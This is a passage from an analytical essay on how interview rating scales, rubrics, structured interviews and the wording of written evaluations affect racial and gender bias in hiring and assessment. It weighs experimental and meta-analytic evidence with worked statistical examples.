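Suppose the software company's scale for listening uses "begins answering before the question is finished" as its anchor for a 2. The support-team candidate did this twice. Because her behaviour matches the anchor so exactly, the interviewer may give her a 2 without considering the other 40 minutes, during which she let him finish. A worse listener with different faults might get a 4 because no anchor matches those faults.

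This would become a difference between groups if the matching behaviour were more common in one of them. Suppose an unrepresentative match lowers a candidate's rating by half a point, and that it happens to 30% of the candidates from one region, where people talk over each other in friendly conversation, and to 10% of everyone else. The first group then loses an average of 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.1 of a point more than the others, even if its members listen equally well and no interviewer is prejudiced against people from the region.

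Half of the participants read the scale before the lectures and half only afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference. The researchers concluded that the anchors probably affected what people recalled or how they judged it, rather than what they noticed. Employers sometimes hide the scale until the notes are finished so that interviewers won't look for behaviour that matches the anchors. This result suggests that hiding the scale doesn't solve the problem, because the anchors influence interviewers when they compare the answer with the scale. A record of the whole answer might help more, since interviewers could check whether the moment that matched an anchor was typical.

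Retranslation, in which experts sort and score example acts, doesn't prevent an example from matching one untypical moment in an interview, because the experts can't know whether an act will be typical of the candidate who does it. General descriptions are less likely to match a single moment exactly, but they tend to bring back words such as "abrasive", so a designer has to weigh one risk against the other.

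### Grading a child's story with and without a rubric

The most direct evidence that a defined scale can reduce racial bias comes from schools. In Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, David Quinn, an education researcher at the University of Southern California, describes asking 1,549 American teachers to grade a short handwritten account of a weekend, supposedly by a boy in second grade. The copies differed only in the name of the boy's brother, which was Dashawn in some, suggesting a Black author, and Connor in the others, suggesting a White one.

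Teachers first rated the story on a seven-point scale from "far below grade level" to "far above grade level", whose levels were not defined. On the next screen they graded it again with a four-point rubric for how well the writer recounted an event, from failing to recount one to giving a well-elaborated account.

| Share of teachers who gave at least this grade | "Connor" | "Dashawn" |
|---|---|---|
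| Grade-level scale: at grade level | 35% | 30% |
| Rubric: recounts an event with some detail | 37% | 37% |

The gap on the vague scale was 4.7 percentage points before rounding. Each teacher saw only one version, so nobody could hide a bias by deliberately giving the two boys the same grade. The threshold was about equally hard to meet on both scales, with roughly a third of teachers rating the story above it, so the rubric did not close the gap just by letting nearly everyone pass.

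It is less clear that the definitions closed the gap. The scales also differed in length, which Quinn acknowledges might have affected the result. They differed in subject too, because a teacher deciding whether a story is "at grade level" can consider spelling, grammar or imagination, while the rubric covers only the recounting of an event. Perhaps teachers were biased about the boy's spelling, which the rubric did not cover. Finally, every teacher used the rubric after already grading the story on the other scale, an order Quinn chose to keep the rubric's criteria from influencing the first grade.

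The size of the effect is uncertain too. If about half the teachers saw each version, the 4.7-point gap has a margin of error of roughly 4.7 points, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. The rubric result has a similar margin, so a bias of two or three points could have gone undetected. However, Quinn reports that other ways of analysing the grades gave similar results.

In exploratory analyses, White teachers using the vague scale were about 8 percentage points less likely to rate the Black child's story at grade level, while teachers of colour showed no such difference. But neither a test of implicit associations nor a question about warmth towards each group identified the biased graders. Only 675 teachers had valid scores on the implicit test, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. If biased raters are this hard to identify, an employer would do better to change the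 scale for everyone than to look for the interviewers who need it.

Grading a story resembles only the strict version of a fact-only form, in which a separate judge scores the interviewer's written record. The teachers had the whole text in front of them and had never met the child. An interviewer using the common form has met the candidate, has probably already formed a view of her, and must score her answer from notes and memory. Quinn expects the findings to apply better to anonymous marking than to teachers who know their pupils. He also warns that earlier research found no gain in reliability from rubrics unless teachers were trained to use them.

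In its review of the article, the Fordham Institute recommends removing identifying information from students' work as a further safeguard. The removal would have to be thorough, because the only clue to the writer's race in the experiment was a single mention of a brother's name. An anonymised interview record could easily contain a detail as revealing.

### Ten points, six points or two

An employer can change the number of points on a scale as well as the anchors that define them. *Scaling Down Inequality* (Rivera and Tilcsik, 2019) examined a large North American university that replaced a ten-point scale for students' ratings of their instructors with a six-point one. In the most male-dominated fields, the change narrowed the gap between ratings of male and female instructors. Something else could have changed at the university at the same time, so Rivera and Tilcsik also ran an experiment.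 All the participants read the same lecture transcript, with the instructor's gender and the number of scale points assigned at random. The number of points again affected the gender gap in ratings.

The researchers suggest that people hesitate to give a woman a ten for a lecture that would earn a man one, because they associate a ten with perfection and brilliance with men. They don't associate a six, the top score on the shorter scale, with perfection in the same way. If this is right, the meaning of the top score matters as much as the number of points, and employers who already use five-point scales have little to gain from removing a point. They might instead reconsider the label for their highest level, since "Outstanding" could cause the same hesitation as a ten. A description of what a candidate has to do to reach that level would give interviewers something to check.

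Botelho, Jun and colleagues (2025) studied customer ratings on an online platform for gig work in *Scale dichotomization reduces customer racial discrimination and income inequality*, published in *Nature*. A news item on the study in JBHE, a journal on Black Americans in higher education, reports that customers gave White workers an average of 4.79 stars out of five and non-White workers 4.72, based on nearly 70,000 ratings (*How Different Rating Systems Affect the Racial Earning Gap in Gig Work*). According to the item, the lower ratings left non-White workers with 91 cents for every dollar that White workers earned, and a switch to thumbs up or thumbs down eliminated the gap.

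A gap of 0.07 stars can reflect a good many customers. If customers gave only fours and fives, 79% of ratings for White workers would be fives, compared with 72% for non-White workers. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* explains that many people rate non-White workers who do well slightly lower, probably without noticing. A customer who is vaguely less pleased can take off one star. If he can only give a thumbs up or a thumbs down, he has to decide whether the job was good or bad, and he would struggle to justify, even to himself, a thumbs down for a properly mended tap.

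A scale with fewer points records less detail. Murray, writing for Rice University's business school, reports the researchers' view that little real detail was lost, because 85% of customers already gave five stars. That reasoning doesn't apply to hiring, because a platform mainly has to identify the few workers who do a bad job, while an employer with eight good candidates and one vacancy has to tell the good ones apart. According to Ravanera, future research still needs to test whether the effect holds in workplaces where people meet in person.

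The effect of bias on pass rates also depends on where the dividing line is set. Suppose men and women give equally good answers, worth 3.4 on average on a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.8, and interviewers take 0.2 off every woman's score. If the employer converts the scores to pass or fail with the line at 2, about 96% of men and 93% of women pass, a gap of three percentage points. With the line at 3.4, about 50% of men and 40% of women pass, a gap of ten points. Gig workers were in the first situation, since nearly all of them did well enough for a thumbs up, whereas candidates for a sought-after job are usually in the second.

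In the invented example, the deduction stays the same whatever the scale. Botelho and colleagues argue that a two-point scale changes how people judge by focusing them on the difference between good and bad work. An interviewer might then stop making the deduction, at least where that difference is clear. For the support-team candidate, "asked for the colleague's reasons: yes or no" gives the interviewer little opportunity to make it. Adding up several such items could separate eight good candidates, which a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating could not do. "Handled the disagreement well: yes or no" also has two points, but it leaves the interviewer as free as before to define "well" differently for a man and a woman.

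## Experiments and pooled studies of whole structured interviews

Researchers have rarely tested anchored scales on their own. They have much more often compared whole structured interviews with looser ones, changing the questions, the scoring and sometimes the notes at the same time. If structured interviews reduce bias, a fact-only form might account for part of the reduction.

### The same candidate in different interviews

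An experimenter can hold the candidate constant by hiring an actor. Kutcher and Bragger (2004), in *Selection Interviews of Overweight Job Applicants*, showed 133 people a videotaped job interview and asked them to rate the candidate. The script was either structured or unstructured, and the candidate was either overweight or of average weight. Participants rated the overweight candidate lower, and the structured interview appeared to reduce the difference. A second experiment gave 137 people the same task and added a further level of structure.

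Levashina and colleagues summarise the result as follows: fixing both the questions and the scoring eliminated the bias, while fixing only the questions reduced it. That would matter for fact-only forms, because notes and rating scales belong to the scoring half of structure. But the second experiment was small. If the researchers divided the 137 participants evenly among six versions of the tape, about 23 people saw each. The difference between the bias under full structure and the bias under partial structure then has a margin of error of about

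1.96 × √(4 / 23) ≈ 0.82 standard deviations.

An experiment of this size can't reliably distinguish "eliminated" from "reduced". Kutcher and Bragger themselves describe their results for mild structure as mixed.

Another difficulty is that the scripts differed, so people who watched the structured interview heard different questions and probably different answers. A rater who has heard how a candidate calmed an angry customer has less need to judge the candidate by his weight than one who has heard him talk about his hobbies. Some of the benefit may come from the information the questions drew out. An interviewer who asked about hobbies and wrote down only facts would not get that part of the benefit.

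Bragger, Kutcher and colleagues (2002), in *The Effects of the Structured Interview On Reducing Biases*, ran a similar experiment on bias against pregnant candidates. They varied whether the interview was structured, whether the candidate was pregnant and whether she was applying to be a high school teacher or a sales representative. Participants were biased against the pregnant candidate overall, and the results suggested that structure reduced this bias.

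In the experiment on physical disability by Brecher and colleagues, structure reduced an unfair advantage for disabled candidates, whereas in the weight and pregnancy experiments it reduced a penalty. All three results fit the idea that raters in structured interviews pay less attention to the characteristic itself. The disability result also makes it less likely that structure just makes raters more generous to anyone they would otherwise reject.

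In *An Examination of the Presence of Weight-Based Bias within the Structured Interview*, a later thesis, 246 undergraduates with moderate levels of prejudice about weight did not rate overweight candidates significantly lower in a structured interview. This result is consistent with Kutcher and Bragger, but the thesis had no unstructured interview for comparison, so it cannot show whether structure removed a bias or the students would have rated the candidates equally anyway.

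The experiments also concern weight, pregnancy and disability, and it is unclear how far the results apply to race or sex. Someone who would openly say that a pregnant applicant will soon be on leave may be more careful to hide a racial preference, especially in an experiment.

### What a smaller gap does to pass rates

Researchers studying race have relied more on pooling ratings from many studies. In 1998, Allen Huffcutt and Philip Roth combined 31 studies. Levashina and colleagues report that they found White applicants scored .25 standard deviations higher than Black applicants and .26 higher than Hispanic applicants. The gap between Black and White applicants was .32 in interviews with little structure and .23 in highly structured ones.

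Even a difference of .09 in d affects who passes. Suppose both groups' ratings follow bell curves with the same spread, and an employer sets a pass mark that 10% of White applicants reach. That mark is 1.28 standard deviations above the White average. With a d of .32, it is 1.28 + .32 = 1.60 standard deviations above the Black average, and about 5.5% of Black applicants reach it. With a d of .23, it is 1.51 standard deviations above the Black average, and about 6.5% reach it.

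| Gap (d) | Black applicants who pass when 10% of White applicants do | Black applicants who pass when 50% of White applicants do |
|---|---|---|
| .32 (little structure) | 5.5% | 37% |
| .23 (high structure) | 6.5% | 41% |
| 0 | 10% | 50% |

Of 1,000 Black applicants for a competitive job, about 65 would pass the structured interview and about 55 would pass the looser one, compared with 100 if there were no gap. Structure would therefore close less than a quarter of the shortfall, assuming it caused the difference at all.

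That assumption may be wrong, because Huffcutt and Roth compared different studies, not the same applicants in two kinds of interview. Employers that structure their interviews may recruit for different jobs or from different places. The type of question mattered about as much as the amount of structure. The gap was .10 when interviewers asked about past behaviour and .20 when they asked about hypothetical situations. An employer could narrow the gap by changing its questions without changing its notes or scales.

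On the other hand, random error, which shrinks d, may hide part of the advantage of structure, because looser interviews contain more of it. Suppose, for illustration, that the reliability of ratings is .60 in loose interviews and .80 in structured ones. Dividing each gap by the square root of reliability gives the gap without random error:

little structure: .32 / √.60 ≈ .41

high structure: .23 / √.80 ≈ .26.

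The difference between the two kinds of interview would then be .15 instead of .09. This still doesn't show how much of either gap comes from differential treatment, because the applicants in these studies gave their own answers, unlike the actors in the experiments.

### A gap that disappeared after 1996

Levashina and colleagues later ran their own pooled analysis, using only interviews that showed some evidence of structure. They took 11 older studies from sources that Huffcutt and Roth had cited, so the older half of their evidence overlaps with the 1998 analysis. They added 10 studies published after 1996. In the table, a positive d means that White, male or non-disabled applicants scored higher.

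| Type of study | d before 1996 | d after 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | .20 | −.02 |
| Real interviews | .28 | −.02 |
| Mock interviews | −.05 | −.03 |
| Race | .20 | −.01 |
| Gender | .14 | −.03 |

The authors conclude that structure greatly reduces group differences, but their analysis can't support that because it includes no unstructured interviews. It shows that the gap between groups within structured interviews was smaller in later studies. More structure doesn't explain the change, since the later interviews didn't have significantly more structured components than the earlier ones.

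The older and newer studies also differed in when interviewers rated applicants. In the older studies, interviewers more often waited until the end of the interview instead of rating each answer as they heard it. Waiting might leave more room for a general impression, and in Wiesner's experiment raters who waited agreed less with each other. But this pattern came from several after-the-fact analyses of only 21 studies, so it could easily be a coincidence. The largest of the newer studies also counts against this explanation. In its interview about hypothetical situations, both interviewers took notes and rated at the end, and the researchers reported no meaningful racial gap.

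The applicants may have changed more than the interviews did. The older studies included applicants for jobs as corrections officers and caretakers, while the large newer ones covered students applying to a manufacturer, applicants for professional jobs with the US government and police candidates. Two groups of university students may differ less in schooling than two groups of applicants for a caretaking job, which would narrow the gap in their answers even if interviewers treated everyone as before. Interviewers may also have become less prejudiced, or more aware that someone might check their ratings.

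The analysis lists 121,571 participants after 1996, including 120,841 in three large field studies. Those studies had only about 33,500 applicants between them, so the larger figure probably counts ratings rather than applicants. In one study, 19,931 applicants each had three interviews scored by two interviewers, which alone makes 119,586 ratings.

The inflated count has less influence on the average than one might fear. Levashina and colleagues gave a study with fewer than 100 participants a weight of 1, a medium-sized study a weight of 2 and a study with more than 500 a weight of 3. The newer studies comprised four small, three medium and three large ones, so the large studies supplied

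(3 × 3) / (4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 3) = 9/19, or about 47%,

of the total weight. The remaining 53% came from seven mock-interview studies with 730 participants in all. Their 95% confidence interval runs from −.42 to .36, so they could be missing a gap larger than the one Huffcutt and Roth found in loose interviews.

### Screening before the interview

Small gaps also need a second look when applicants have already passed a test. Suppose White applicants average 0.8 standard deviations higher than Black applicants on a written test and 0.4 higher in the interview. Within each group, test and interview scores correlate at .4. The employer interviews only those who score at least half a standard deviation above the White average on the test. Measured from that average, the White applicants who get through have a mean test score of 1.14 and the Black applicants 0.97. The test gap among them has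 shrunk from 0.80 to 0.17, and the interview gap shrinks with it:

0.40 − 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.17) ≈ 0.15.

Interview ratings also vary a little less among the applicants who reach the interview, which makes d about .16. That is less than half what it would have been if everyone had been interviewed with the same questions, scale and interviewers. This effect is called *range restriction*, and it can make an interview look fairer than it would if it were the first stage of selection.

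After correcting for earlier screening, Roth and colleagues got d values of .36 and .56 for two forms of a structured behavioural interview. If 10% of White applicants pass, about 5.0% of Black applicants pass at a d of .36 and about 3.3% at a d of .56. Both rates are below the 5.5% implied by Huffcutt and Roth's figure for loose interviews. The comparison is unfair to structured interviews, because the corrected figures describe all applicants, while the pooled ones come from studies that often ignored earlier screening. But it does show that an employer can't assume a reassuring d from the literature will hold in its own applicant pool.

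Bobko and Roth (2013) point out that d is subject to many of the same distortions as validity. The two are closely related, since one can convert d into a correlation between group membership and score. Correcting for range restriction therefore requires knowing how an employer chose the people it interviewed. A correction that suits an employer that screens applicants with a strict test before interviews will exaggerate the gap at one that interviews everybody.

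### Favouring people from one's own group

Even when two groups have equal average scores, interviewers may favour candidates who resemble them. McCarthy, Van Iddekinge and Campion (2010), in *Are Highly Structured Job Interviews Resistant to Demographic Similarity Effects?*, looked for this in the interviews of 19,931 applicants for professional jobs at a US government agency. The agency randomly assigned two of its 207 interviewers to each applicant. The pair held three interviews of about 20 minutes, one each on the applicant's experience, hypothetical situations and past behaviour. Interviewers had two days of training and scored each quality on a seven-point anchored scale. The researchers tried to include all 15 components of structure.

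If interviewers favour their own group, Black interviewers should rate Black applicants higher, relative to White applicants, than White interviewers do. The researchers found no significant effect of this kind for race or sex, using a model that accounted for many ratings sharing an interviewer or an applicant. They call the findings "unequivocal", and none of the effects they report in detail exceeded 0.02 standard deviations.

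Their raw averages are less tidy:

| Interview | Black applicants, White interviewers | Black applicants, Black interviewers | White applicants, White interviewers | White applicants, Black interviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 5.31 | 5.57 | 5.14 | 5.14 |
| Hypothetical situations | 4.97 | 5.21 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| Past behaviour | 5.24 | 5.49 | 5.15 | 5.16 |

Black and White interviewers gave White applicants nearly the same scores. But in all three interviews, Black interviewers scored Black applicants about a quarter of a point higher than White interviewers did, roughly a third of a standard deviation. The agency assigned interviewers at random, so Black and White interviewers should have seen applicants of similar quality.

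Chance may explain some of this. Only 34 interviewers were Black, and they gave Black applicants just 273 scores in each interview. The three interviews also involved the same people, so they aren't three separate confirmations. The model may also have missed something, because it probably relies heavily on comparing two interviewers who saw the same applicant, and such pairs tended to agree. If a White interviewer rated a Black applicant higher because a Black colleague was in the room, both scores would rise, and the model could attribute the rise to the applicant. The researchers tested the composition of the panel separately and found no meaningful effect, but "unequivocal" still seems too strong.

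The results for sex also depend on the method of calculation. Women's raw averages were 0.11 to 0.17 points higher than men's, or about 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations, but the model's reported effects were only 0.03 to 0.04. Neither figure shows whether interviewers favoured women or whether women gave better answers.

The study can't show what effect structure had, because the agency didn't use unstructured interviews for comparison. Earlier research doesn't settle the question. McCarthy and colleagues list a study of unstructured interviews with 400 applicants to Irish banks, in which interviewers did not significantly favour their own sex either. They also list a study of 153 police officers seeking promotion to sergeant, in which similarity of race had a medium-sized effect even though the interviews were reportedly highly structured. A much larger study of structured interviews, with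 12,203 students and 708 college recruiters, found no effect of race or sex. The large studies deserve more weight, and they suggest that favouritism towards one's own group is usually small in structured interviews. Whether it is larger in unstructured ones is much less clear.

### How well structured interviews predict performance

The case for structured interviews is stronger on validity. Levashina and colleagues list twelve pooled analyses that support structured interviews over unstructured ones. Researchers have since revised the size of the advantage.

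The revision concerns range restriction again. Validity looks lower when a study includes only people who were hired, because the weak candidates are missing. Researchers correct for this with a formula. If r is the observed correlation and U is the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among the people in the study, then

corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

With an observed r of .30 and applicants' scores spread 1.5 times as widely, the corrected value is about .43. The formula is sound, but researchers often took U from studies of applicants, where it can be large, and applied it to all the other studies. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that about 80% of validity studies test existing employees, whom the employer hired by other means. These employees' scores are usually spread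 almost as widely as applicants' scores, so U is close to 1 and the corrected value should stay close to .30.

Sackett and co-authors published revised estimates in 2022. The table compares them with the 1998 estimates for two kinds of interview and three kinds of test. The revised estimates still correct for errors in measuring job performance. About nine in ten settings should have a validity above the lower value.

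| Method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, revised | Lower value | Black–White gap (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 | .23 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 | .54 |
| Work sample test | .54 | .33 | .21 | .67 |
| Cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 | .79 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 | .32 |

Structured interviews now have the highest average validity of the methods reviewed, and their lead over unstructured interviews has grown from .13 to .23. If an employer hired everyone it interviewed, about 64 in 100 people rated in the top half by a structured interview would perform in the top half, compared with 56 for an unstructured one. The racial gap is also much smaller for structured interviews than for the three tests. An employer that replaced a cognitive test with a structured interview could therefore expect better predictions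 on average and more even pass rates across racial groups. This is a stronger practical argument for structured interviews than any that comes from comparing them with unstructured ones.

The gaps for interviews, .23 and .32, match Huffcutt and Roth's 1998 figures. They are probably the old estimates passed on through a later review, so they aren't independent evidence that structure narrows the gap.

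### Why structured interviews vary so much

The average of .42 conceals a lot of variation. In *Structured interviews: moving beyond mean validity*, Huffcutt and Murphy (2023) welcome the high average but find the spread "concerning". The standard deviation of validity across settings is .19 for structured interviews and .16 for unstructured ones. If validities follow bell curves, the chance that a randomly chosen structured interview predicts performance worse than a randomly chosen unstructured one depends on

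(.42 − .19) / √(.19² + .16²) ≈ 0.93,

which corresponds to a probability of about 18%. An employer can thus adopt a structured interview and still do worse than a competitor whose managers chat freely.

Huffcutt and Murphy suspect that part of the spread arises because the interviews studied differ in how many components of structure they use and which ones. Researchers have hardly explored how these components affect validity, separately or in combination.

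The same question can also draw different kinds of evidence from different candidates. In an example from Huffcutt and Murphy, a question about handling an angry client might lead a candidate to describe either their best performance or an ordinary day. People's best and typical behaviour are only weakly related, so these answers are evidence about different things. Even if both candidates answer truthfully and the interviewer records their answers accurately, a colleague comparing the records could be comparing one candidate's best day with another's average one. Huffcutt and Murphy suggest asking for an occasion when the candidate was particularly effective, if that is what the employer wants to know.

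Candidates also have to understand a question, search their memory, choose an example, recall its details and turn it into a story, often within seconds. Someone who has handled hundreds of angry customers may find a good example faster than someone who has handled three. Some candidates are also good talkers. Huffcutt and Murphy imagine a technically excellent accountant who seems distant in the interview and loses to a livelier but less capable rival. A fact-only form might stop the interviewer from writing "distant", but it would do less about the rival's longer and better-told examples, which would fill the record with favourable facts.

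Pooled results confirm that structure reduces the influence of self-presentation on ratings but doesn't remove it. Levashina and colleagues cite a 2009 analysis of the tactics candidates use to make a good impression. The correlation between ratings and verbal tactics, such as self-promotion, was .27 in loose interviews and .17 in highly structured ones. For non-verbal tactics, such as smiling and eye contact, it was .40 in loose interviews and .30 in highly structured ones. Smiling may help someone do a customer support job, but in other jobs it mostly distracts the interviewer.

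Structure can even encourage some of these tactics. Across four studies with 467 participants, candidates promoted themselves 0.48 standard deviations more when interviewers asked about past behaviour than when they asked about hypothetical situations. Questions about past behaviour also suit a fact-only form, because they ask for events that an interviewer can write down. If members of one group have learned to say "I" and members of another to say "we", the first group may get credit for more achievements even when the record is accurate. A planned follow-up question, such as "What was your own part in it?", would help more than a rule about adjectives.

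### Separating the record from everything else

Most structured interviews in the research don't appear to have relied on fact-only notes. Fewer than one in five of the published interviews that Levashina and colleagues surveyed reportedly included detailed notes. If most of the others really had none, structured interviews' higher validity and smaller gaps must come largely from something other than notes, which might add to these benefits or make no difference.

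McCarthy and colleagues include notes in their explanation of the results. They start from the theory that people first place a stranger in a category such as "woman" or "Black", then revise their impression if they have the motivation, attention and relevant information to do so. Interviewers on a panel may have to justify their ratings to each other, which should motivate them. Job-related questions supply relevant information, and notes keep the interviewer's attention on the candidate. They cite a 2003 experiment in which recalling specific characteristics of a person made people less able to remember the stereotyped ones.

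They also cite the 1999 note-taking experiment by Biesanz, Neuberg and colleagues, but the benefit found there did not extend to ratings of specific characteristics, which is the kind of rating used in structured interviews. At the government agency, every interviewer received the same training, panels, questions, scales and instruction about notes. Because all 15 components were present for everyone, the ratings can't be used to work out which of them mattered.

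A direct test, which would vary only the instruction about notes, could isolate their effect, but it would have to be very large. Suppose raters who write freely take 0.30 standard deviations off one group's ratings, and raters who write only facts take off 0.15. The experiment would need four versions, with a candidate from either group and either instruction. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, the number of raters in each version would have to be about

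4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.15² ≈ 1,400.

That makes about 5,600 raters in all, 40 times as many as in Kutcher and Bragger's second experiment. Having each rater judge several candidates would reduce the number, but raters who saw candidates from both groups might guess the experiment's purpose and adjust their scores.

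## Analyses of written evaluations from real organisations

Employers and universities hold many thousands of evaluations written for real decisions. Researchers can analyse them to see how evaluators describe men and women in their own words, and therefore what a fact-only form would remove. But researchers rarely know how well the people being evaluated performed, and many evaluators had probably made up their minds before writing.

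### Abstract criticism at the University of Bologna

The most direct evidence about adjectives comes from faculty hiring committees at the University of Bologna. Rubini and Menegatti (2014), in *Hindering Women's Careers in Academia*, analysed 814 judgements from public records of 36 selection procedures. The 93 men and 46 women on the committees had judged 118 male and 76 female applicants.

The researchers coded the judgements with Semin and Fiedler's linguistic category model. Coders who use it usually give a descriptive action verb 1 point, an interpretive action verb 2, a state verb 3 and an adjective 4, then average the positive and negative terms separately. If an interviewer wrote that the support-team candidate "spoke before I had finished", "rushed me" and "is arrogant", his criticism would score (1 + 2 + 4) / 3 ≈ 2.3. Without the last remark, it would score 1.5. The score measures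 how abstract the criticism is, regardless of how much there is.

Committee members criticised women in more abstract terms than men and praised them in more concrete ones. These invented remarks show the pattern:

| | About a man | About a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "He is original." | "She published a new method." |
| Criticism | "He published one article last year." | "She is unproductive." |

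The difference came mainly from negative adjectives and appeared only in male members' evaluations. This makes it harder to argue that the women were simply weaker applicants, because female members would presumably have noticed that too. But the study included only 46 female members, so it could have missed a smaller difference in their wording. Rubini and Menegatti report similar evidence from an international bank's judgements of job applicants.

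### Concrete wording weakens praise too

Committees vary their wording for reasons other than gender. Rubini and Menegatti (2008), in *Linguistic bias in personnel selection*, found that hiring committees praised the applicants they chose more abstractly, and criticised them more concretely, than they did the applicants they rejected. Reports by individual members showed the same pattern. Members also criticised applicants more concretely when the applicants belonged to their own organisation or depended on them at work.

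A fact-only form would therefore weaken praise as well as criticism. "Brilliant" suggests that a candidate will do well in future, while "solved the problem in ten minutes" describes one occasion. If the rule applies to every remark about every candidate, no candidate is helped by "brilliant" or hurt by "arrogant". If interviewers can choose when to follow it, they can describe a favoured candidate's faults and other candidates' merits as isolated events.

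Suppose that the advantage a candidate gets from wording equals the abstraction of the praise minus the abstraction of the criticism. Real readers won't be this mechanical, but invented scores show how much the details of the rule could matter:

| Rule | Man | Woman | Man's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.0 | 3.0 − 3.0 = 0 | 1.0 |
| Only criticism has to be factual | 3.5 − 1.0 = 2.5 | 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 | 0.5 |
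| Everything has to be factual | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 | 0 |
| Facts are optional, and the interviewer uses them to help the man | 3.5 − 1.0 = 2.5 | 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0 | 4.5 |

An employer that bans words like "abrasive" but allows "brilliant" has adopted the second rule. Advice to "be specific where possible" could lead to the last one.

Group discussion can make the difference larger. *From the individual to the group* (Menegatti and Rubini, 2012) compared individual judgements of applicants with those committees then wrote together. In the joint judgements, criticism of rejected applicants became more abstract and criticism of chosen applicants became more concrete. An employer that keeps only the panel's agreed write-up may therefore be keeping the more slanted text.

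### A larger Italian study that found no difference

Casamonti and Zinovyeva (2024), in *Gendered Language in Academic Evaluations*, analysed about 295,000 reports on academics who wanted to qualify for promotion in Italy between 2012 and 2014. A lottery chose the five evaluators for each field from eligible volunteers, so male and female evaluators could not choose whom they assessed. The researchers measured the reports' length, readability, originality and tone, and compared men and women with similar publication records.

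The researchers found no overall gender difference in tone or style, and male and female evaluators wrote similarly. Before they accounted for publications, women had received slightly less positive reports, so someone using a simpler analysis could have mistaken a difference in publication records for bias. Among highly productive academics in the social sciences and humanities, a small gap of about 0.03 standard deviations in favour of men remained.

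Casamonti and Zinovyeva measured tone using only adjectives and adverbs. They did not measure abstraction, so their study does not repeat the Bologna one. But if evaluators across Italy had reserved adjectives for women's faults and men's merits, the adjectives about women should have been more negative on average. They were not, which counts against treating the Bologna pattern as a general habit of evaluators.

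The studies may differ because the Bologna committees had to choose between applicants, whereas any number of academics could qualify in the national scheme. The national evaluators also judged little besides research. An interviewer sees a candidate's manner too, and so may have more opportunity to call her "arrogant". Public scrutiny is a less likely explanation, since both sets of reports were public.

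The national evaluators wrote longer and more positive reports about their own co-authors and colleagues, so the method could detect at least one kind of bias.

### Different reasons for similar hiring rates

Evaluators can also discuss different qualities in men and women. Moscatelli, Menegatti and colleagues (2020), in *Men Should Be Competent, Women Should Have It All*, examined 68 reports on applicants for customer service jobs at an Italian bank in 2010. Three professional selectors had assessed each applicant with a cognitive test, a group exercise and an interview. The bank hired 18 of the 39 women (46%) and 13 of the 29 men (45%).

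Two coders counted words about competence, sociability and morality (which included reliability). Most of the selectors' criticism of rejected men concerned competence, while their criticism of rejected women was proportionately less about competence and more about sociability and morality. They also praised the women they hired more for sociability and morality, and less for competence, than the men they hired.

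The hiring rates were nearly identical even though the reasons differed, which shows that an employer can't infer different hiring rates from different wording. The similar rates don't prove that the selectors were fair, because with so few applicants the difference between the rates has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

A ban on adjectives might not remove this difference, because selectors could still record different kinds of facts about men and women. A form that requires evidence on the same competencies for everyone would address the problem more directly.

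Women may slant their descriptions too. *Linguistic gender bias in personnel selection* (Prati, Kana Kenfack and Rubini, 2018) reports that, in a public organisation, male selectors credited male candidates with more competence, and female selectors credited female candidates with more sociability. Both groups credited candidates of their own sex with more morality.

### When comments and ratings disagree

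Monica Biernat, M. J. Tocci and Joan Williams compared the comments and ratings that senior lawyers at a Wall Street firm gave 234 junior lawyers. According to ABA Journal's *Study Finds Disconnect Between Numbers and Narratives in Associate Job Reviews*, the comments on women were at least as favourable as those on men, but men received higher ratings. About 14% of men and 5% of women scored above 4.5 out of 5, roughly the score that lawyers at the firm thought they needed for partnership. The exact ratio between those percentages is uncertain because they represent few people, about 21 men and 4 women if 35% of the junior lawyers were women.

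*Inconsistent evaluations may affect promotion of women in law firms* (2011), a release from the journal's publisher, adds that men whose comments contained more words like "excellent" and "stellar" had higher ratings. Women received more of these words than men did, but the words were unrelated to their ratings. The senior lawyers had little reason to soften a woman's low score with praise, since the junior lawyers could not read the comments directly. The researchers suspected that stereotypes had raised men's ratings. Biernat's shifting standards model offers an explanation, which is that "excellent" may mean "excellent for a woman".

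Independent readers who did not know the lawyers' sex judged the competence described in the comments to be about equal for men and women. These readers had much the same role as the separate judge on a strict fact-only form. If the firm had based promotions on their judgments, women would probably have done better than they did on the ratings. That would have been fairer if the comments reflected the lawyers' actual work more accurately than the ratings did, but the researchers could not observe that work.

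Men and women given the same description can also receive different ratings. In *Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life*, Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues (2020) coded 88 features of language in performance reviews at a large American technology company, separating what managers noticed from how much they valued it. Managers were equally likely to credit men and women with technical ability, but they called women too aggressive and men too soft. "Taking charge" was associated with the highest ratings for men but not for women. In *The Language of Gender Bias in Performance Reviews*, an article from Stanford's business school, Nittle (2021) reports that a remark about needing better technical skills was associated with worse results only for women.

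A fact-only form might replace "too aggressive" with a description of what a woman did, but it would not stop a manager from rating her a 3 and a man a 5 for taking charge of a meeting in the same way.

The direction of the difference may depend on the company. In *Gender stereotypes, language and performance*, Della Giusta, Jaworska and colleagues (2026) had linguists code 1,054 written evaluations from an international services company. Managers used *agentive* words, which describe someone as assertive or competitive, at about the same rate for men and women. Women whose evaluations contained more agentive words tended to have higher performance scores, but men's scores hardly varied with the use of these words.

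The number of evaluations makes this result look more secure than it is. There were only 164 employees, so each person's single score appeared about six times in the analysis. The difference between men and women was significant only at the 10% level, and it weakened when the researchers accounted for differences between managers. The result is still a reason not to assume that assertive descriptions always help men more.

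### Asking reviewers for examples

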